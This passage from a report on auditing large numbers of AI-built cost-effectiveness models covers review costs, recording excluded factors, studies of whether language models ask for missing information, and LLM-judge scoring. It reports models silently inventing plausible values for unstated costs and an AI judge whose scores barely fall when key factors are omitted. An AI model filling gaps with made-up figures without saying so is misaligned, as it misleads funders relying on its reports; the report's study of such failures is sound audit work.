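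| AI reviewer with GiveWell's prompt | A literature overview and a long prompt | 75 minutes | Absent factors and ignored dependences | 85% of critiques, later about 70% | Published research and a reader who knows the programme |
| Multi-agent pipeline | About $30 | About two hours to read 28 critiques | Absent factors | Unknown | Published research and the spreadsheet |
| Human red teaming | Ten person-weeks | Ten person-weeks | All kinds | Not measured | Experienced researchers |

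An auditor can run the solver tests on every model. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* reports solver calls that take milliseconds, so at 10 milliseconds per call, 1,000 audits would take about four minutes. AI validation is also possible at this scale. If each validation used as much computing as Chhatwal and colleagues needed for the semaglutide model, 1,000 validations would take 3.7 billion tokens and about 1,080 hours, which could be split across many computers. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, they would cost about $11,000.

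The costs grow with absent factors, which usually need a person's judgement.

### The arithmetic of human review

At 75 minutes each, 1,000 models take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks for one person. This table shows what those hours yield if an AI reviewer writes 15 critiques per model:

| | 15% useful | 30% useful |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques to read | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Useful critiques | 2,250 | 4,500 |
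| Other critiques | 12,750 | 10,500 |
| Staff hours | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Staff minutes per useful critique | 33 | 17 |

A better AI reviewer makes each hour of staff time more productive but doesn't reduce the hours needed, because staff still have to read everything. Total hours may rise, since staff have twice as many useful critiques to follow up.

The only way to reduce the reading would be to filter the critiques before people see them. AI systems didn't help with filtering in GiveWell's trial, and the agents in the multi-agent pipeline kept 28 of 31 critiques. At 28 critiques per model and GiveWell's pace of four minutes per critique, 1,000 models would require almost 1,900 hours of reading, and the AI would cost $30,000.

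Suppose a better filter kept 80% of the useful critiques and removed 70% of the others. In the 15% case, staff would read 1,800 useful critiques and 3,825 others, which would take 375 hours instead of 1,000. They would also lose 450 useful critiques without knowing it, so someone should regularly read a sample of what the filter rejects.

### Recording exclusions

An auditor can avoid some of this reading if the AI system lists candidate factors before building the model and records, for each one it leaves out, the reason and the likely size of the effect. Part of the record for the chlorination model might look like this, with invented sizes:

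| Factor left out | Reason | Likely effect on deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households that use the chlorine | The brief gives no figure | −60% to 0% |
| Muddy water | No data for the region | −10% to 0% |
| Benefit to older children | The brief covers only under-fives | 0% to +10% |
| Harmful by-products of chlorine | No estimate found | Unknown |

The last row comes from a concern in GiveWell's trial. Repeated chlorination of water that contains a lot of natural organic matter can produce compounds that may cause cancer or harm pregnancies.

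A program can compare the last column with the model's break-even point, a 17% loss of benefit, and flag household use for a person to review. It should also flag any effect marked "unknown" and check whether several small effects could add up to 17%. The AI system's guesses are good enough for deciding what a person should review, but not for changing the estimate.

Records in a common format become more useful as the number of models grows. If 39 of 40 water models list household use and one doesn't, a program can flag the exception.

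### Do AI systems ask for missing information?

When a brief omits an important figure, the AI system could ask for it, but in practice it often guesses. *OptiMind* (2025) describes a problem about assigning aircraft to routes that listed two of the costs, followed by "and so on". OpenAI's o-series models made up plausible values for the rest.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The language models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models did not clearly do better.

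Knowing what to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed one necessary fact from each problem and had language models choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. For example, you can't work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one without knowing how many she started with. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of school maths word problems, but on only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems. Counting only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the full information barely changed the scores.

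Real briefs often lack several facts at once. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to such cases with newer systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Suppose an animal that can swim is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Identifying it may require knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

The systems almost always recognized that a logic problem was incomplete, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. No system picked the right pair in more than 40% of cases, or the right set of three in more than 20%. They also tended to stop asking questions too early. An irrelevant first question did little harm if the next one was relevant, which suggests that continuing to ask matters more than choosing the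 right first question.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to auditing a brief. The researchers took 100 complete optimization problems and hid 178 requirements, such as whether a courier has to return to the depot. A simulated user answered the systems' questions but volunteered nothing. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered every important requirement in 58% of runs.

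The team then tried to improve the results with a method called InterOPT, which keeps a running list of gaps in the brief. At each turn it looks for gaps in six categories, including objectives, time limits, and whether a rule is strict or flexible. It ties each question to a gap on the list. This table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Questions per brief | Runs that recovered every important requirement | Unconfirmed assumptions per run |
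|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.4 | 50.6% | 0.69 |
| With a second check before it stops asking | 2.9 | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| InterOPT | 10.0 | 67.5% | 0.37 |

Over 1,000 briefs, InterOPT would ask about 7,700 more questions than the ordinary prompt and complete 169 more briefs, or roughly 45 extra questions per additional completed brief. With open-ended questions, its advantage was smaller, and it stopped too early in 41% of runs. A funder could reduce the number of questions by merging them, for example by answering "How many families use chlorine?" once for all water programmes in a region.

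Answers to questions improve the models when the missing information is a number. Sadeghi and colleagues hid important numbers in 1,723 optimization problems from seven collections. SAILOR's results matched the correct value in 6% to 34% of cases without questions, depending on the collection, and in 27% to 88% with an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. Part of the gain may come from a step in which the AI system revised its remaining guesses. With a weaker AI system writing the code, the match rate on industrial problems fell from 64% to 10%, because filling in a number can't fix a model with the wrong structure.

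The simulated users in these two optimization tests could answer every question, while a real charity may not know how many families will use its chlorine. It is still worth asking, because if the charity says it doesn't know, the AI system can include the usage rate as an uncertain quantity instead of assuming it is 100%.

Asking more clarifying questions is not always better. *LHAW* (2026), which tested AI agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions, found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

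### Would an automatic score fall if a factor were missing?

It would be cheaper still to have a language model grade every model and review only those with low scores. QURI used this kind of grading in a competition for Fermi estimates in February 2025, with a $300 prize. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, and the averages counted as follows:

- surprise: 40%
- relevance to the communities running and entering the competition: 20%
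- robustness: 20%
- model quality: 20%

Accounting for all key factors was one of seven criteria under model quality. If the seven counted equally, an entry that failed this one completely would lose about 0.3 out of 10. An omission can also make a result more surprising, as when leaving out household use makes chlorination look twice as effective. One extra point for surprise adds 0.4, which is more than the omission loses.

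In *Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results*, the winning entry estimated that climate migrants would produce nearly 300,000 additional patents, worth about $148 billion over 30 years. The AI judge noted in one run that the estimate left out diminishing returns as more migrants arrive, in another that it gave little weight to lost innovation in the countries they leave, and in the third that it left out possible correlations between inputs. The judge still gave it 7, 7 and 7.5 for robustness, the highest average of the eight entries. No entry averaged below 5 for robustness or quality, although the instructions defined 5 as the median expectation.

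QURI wanted interesting estimates and never presented the score as an audit. The results suggest that the judge's comments are more useful than its scores. The judge named a different omission in each run, so an auditor could combine the comments from several runs into a list and ignore the scores. An auditor could test whether the scores respond to omissions by removing a key factor from some sound estimates and having the judge grade both versions.

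Scoring models by how narrow their ranges are is more problematic, because leaving out an uncertain factor narrows the range. In an essay on evaluating AI-built models, QURI suggests that if a model handles uncertainty in a calibrated way, a narrower range than an intuitive guess may indicate greater accuracy, and that this could help filter models. Unless someone has checked the calibration against real outcomes, such a filter could favour the less complete model.

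### An order of work

An auditor with 1,000 models could proceed as follows:

1. Have the AI system list candidate factors, ask about gaps in the brief, and write the exclusion record before it builds each model.
2. Run the automatic tests on every model, fix what they find, and run them again. A number that never affects the result is easy to confirm, and fixing it first saves reviewers from studying a broken model.
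3. Rank the models by the money at stake and by how small an omission could reverse the decision. Rejected programmes belong in the ranking too, because a missing benefit could reverse a rejection.
4. Use AI reviewers on the highest-ranked models, and have people who know the programmes read the critiques.
5. Pick a random sample of the remaining models, including those with clean reports, and review them in depth.
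6. Search all 1,000 models for any omission that the sample reveals.

Suppose staff spend 75 minutes on each of the top 100 models and four hours on each of 50 models from the other 900. The total is 325 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to read critiques of every model.

If six of the 50 sampled models have a material omission, the estimated rate is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 24%, or roughly 50 to 215 of the 900 models. If the in-depth review finds only 70% of omissions, the best estimate rises to 17%. Even if the review finds none in the sample, up to about 6% of the 900 could still have a material omission that the same review would catch.

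The chlorination model passes every test in step 2, so the other steps have to find any omitted factor. In step 1, the AI system might ask what share of households will use the chlorine. If the charity says half will, the cost per death averted becomes $33,300, and the funder can reject the programme after a single question.

If the AI system doesn't ask, the outcome depends on the size of the grant. A $2 million programme with a margin of only 17% would rank near the top, where an AI reviewer and a person who knows water programmes would have a good chance of noticing the omission. A $20,000 programme would probably stay among the other 900, with about a 6% chance of entering the sample. But AI systems tend to repeat their omissions. If 40 small water models all leave out household use, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one. Once a reviewer notices the omission, a search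 can find the others.
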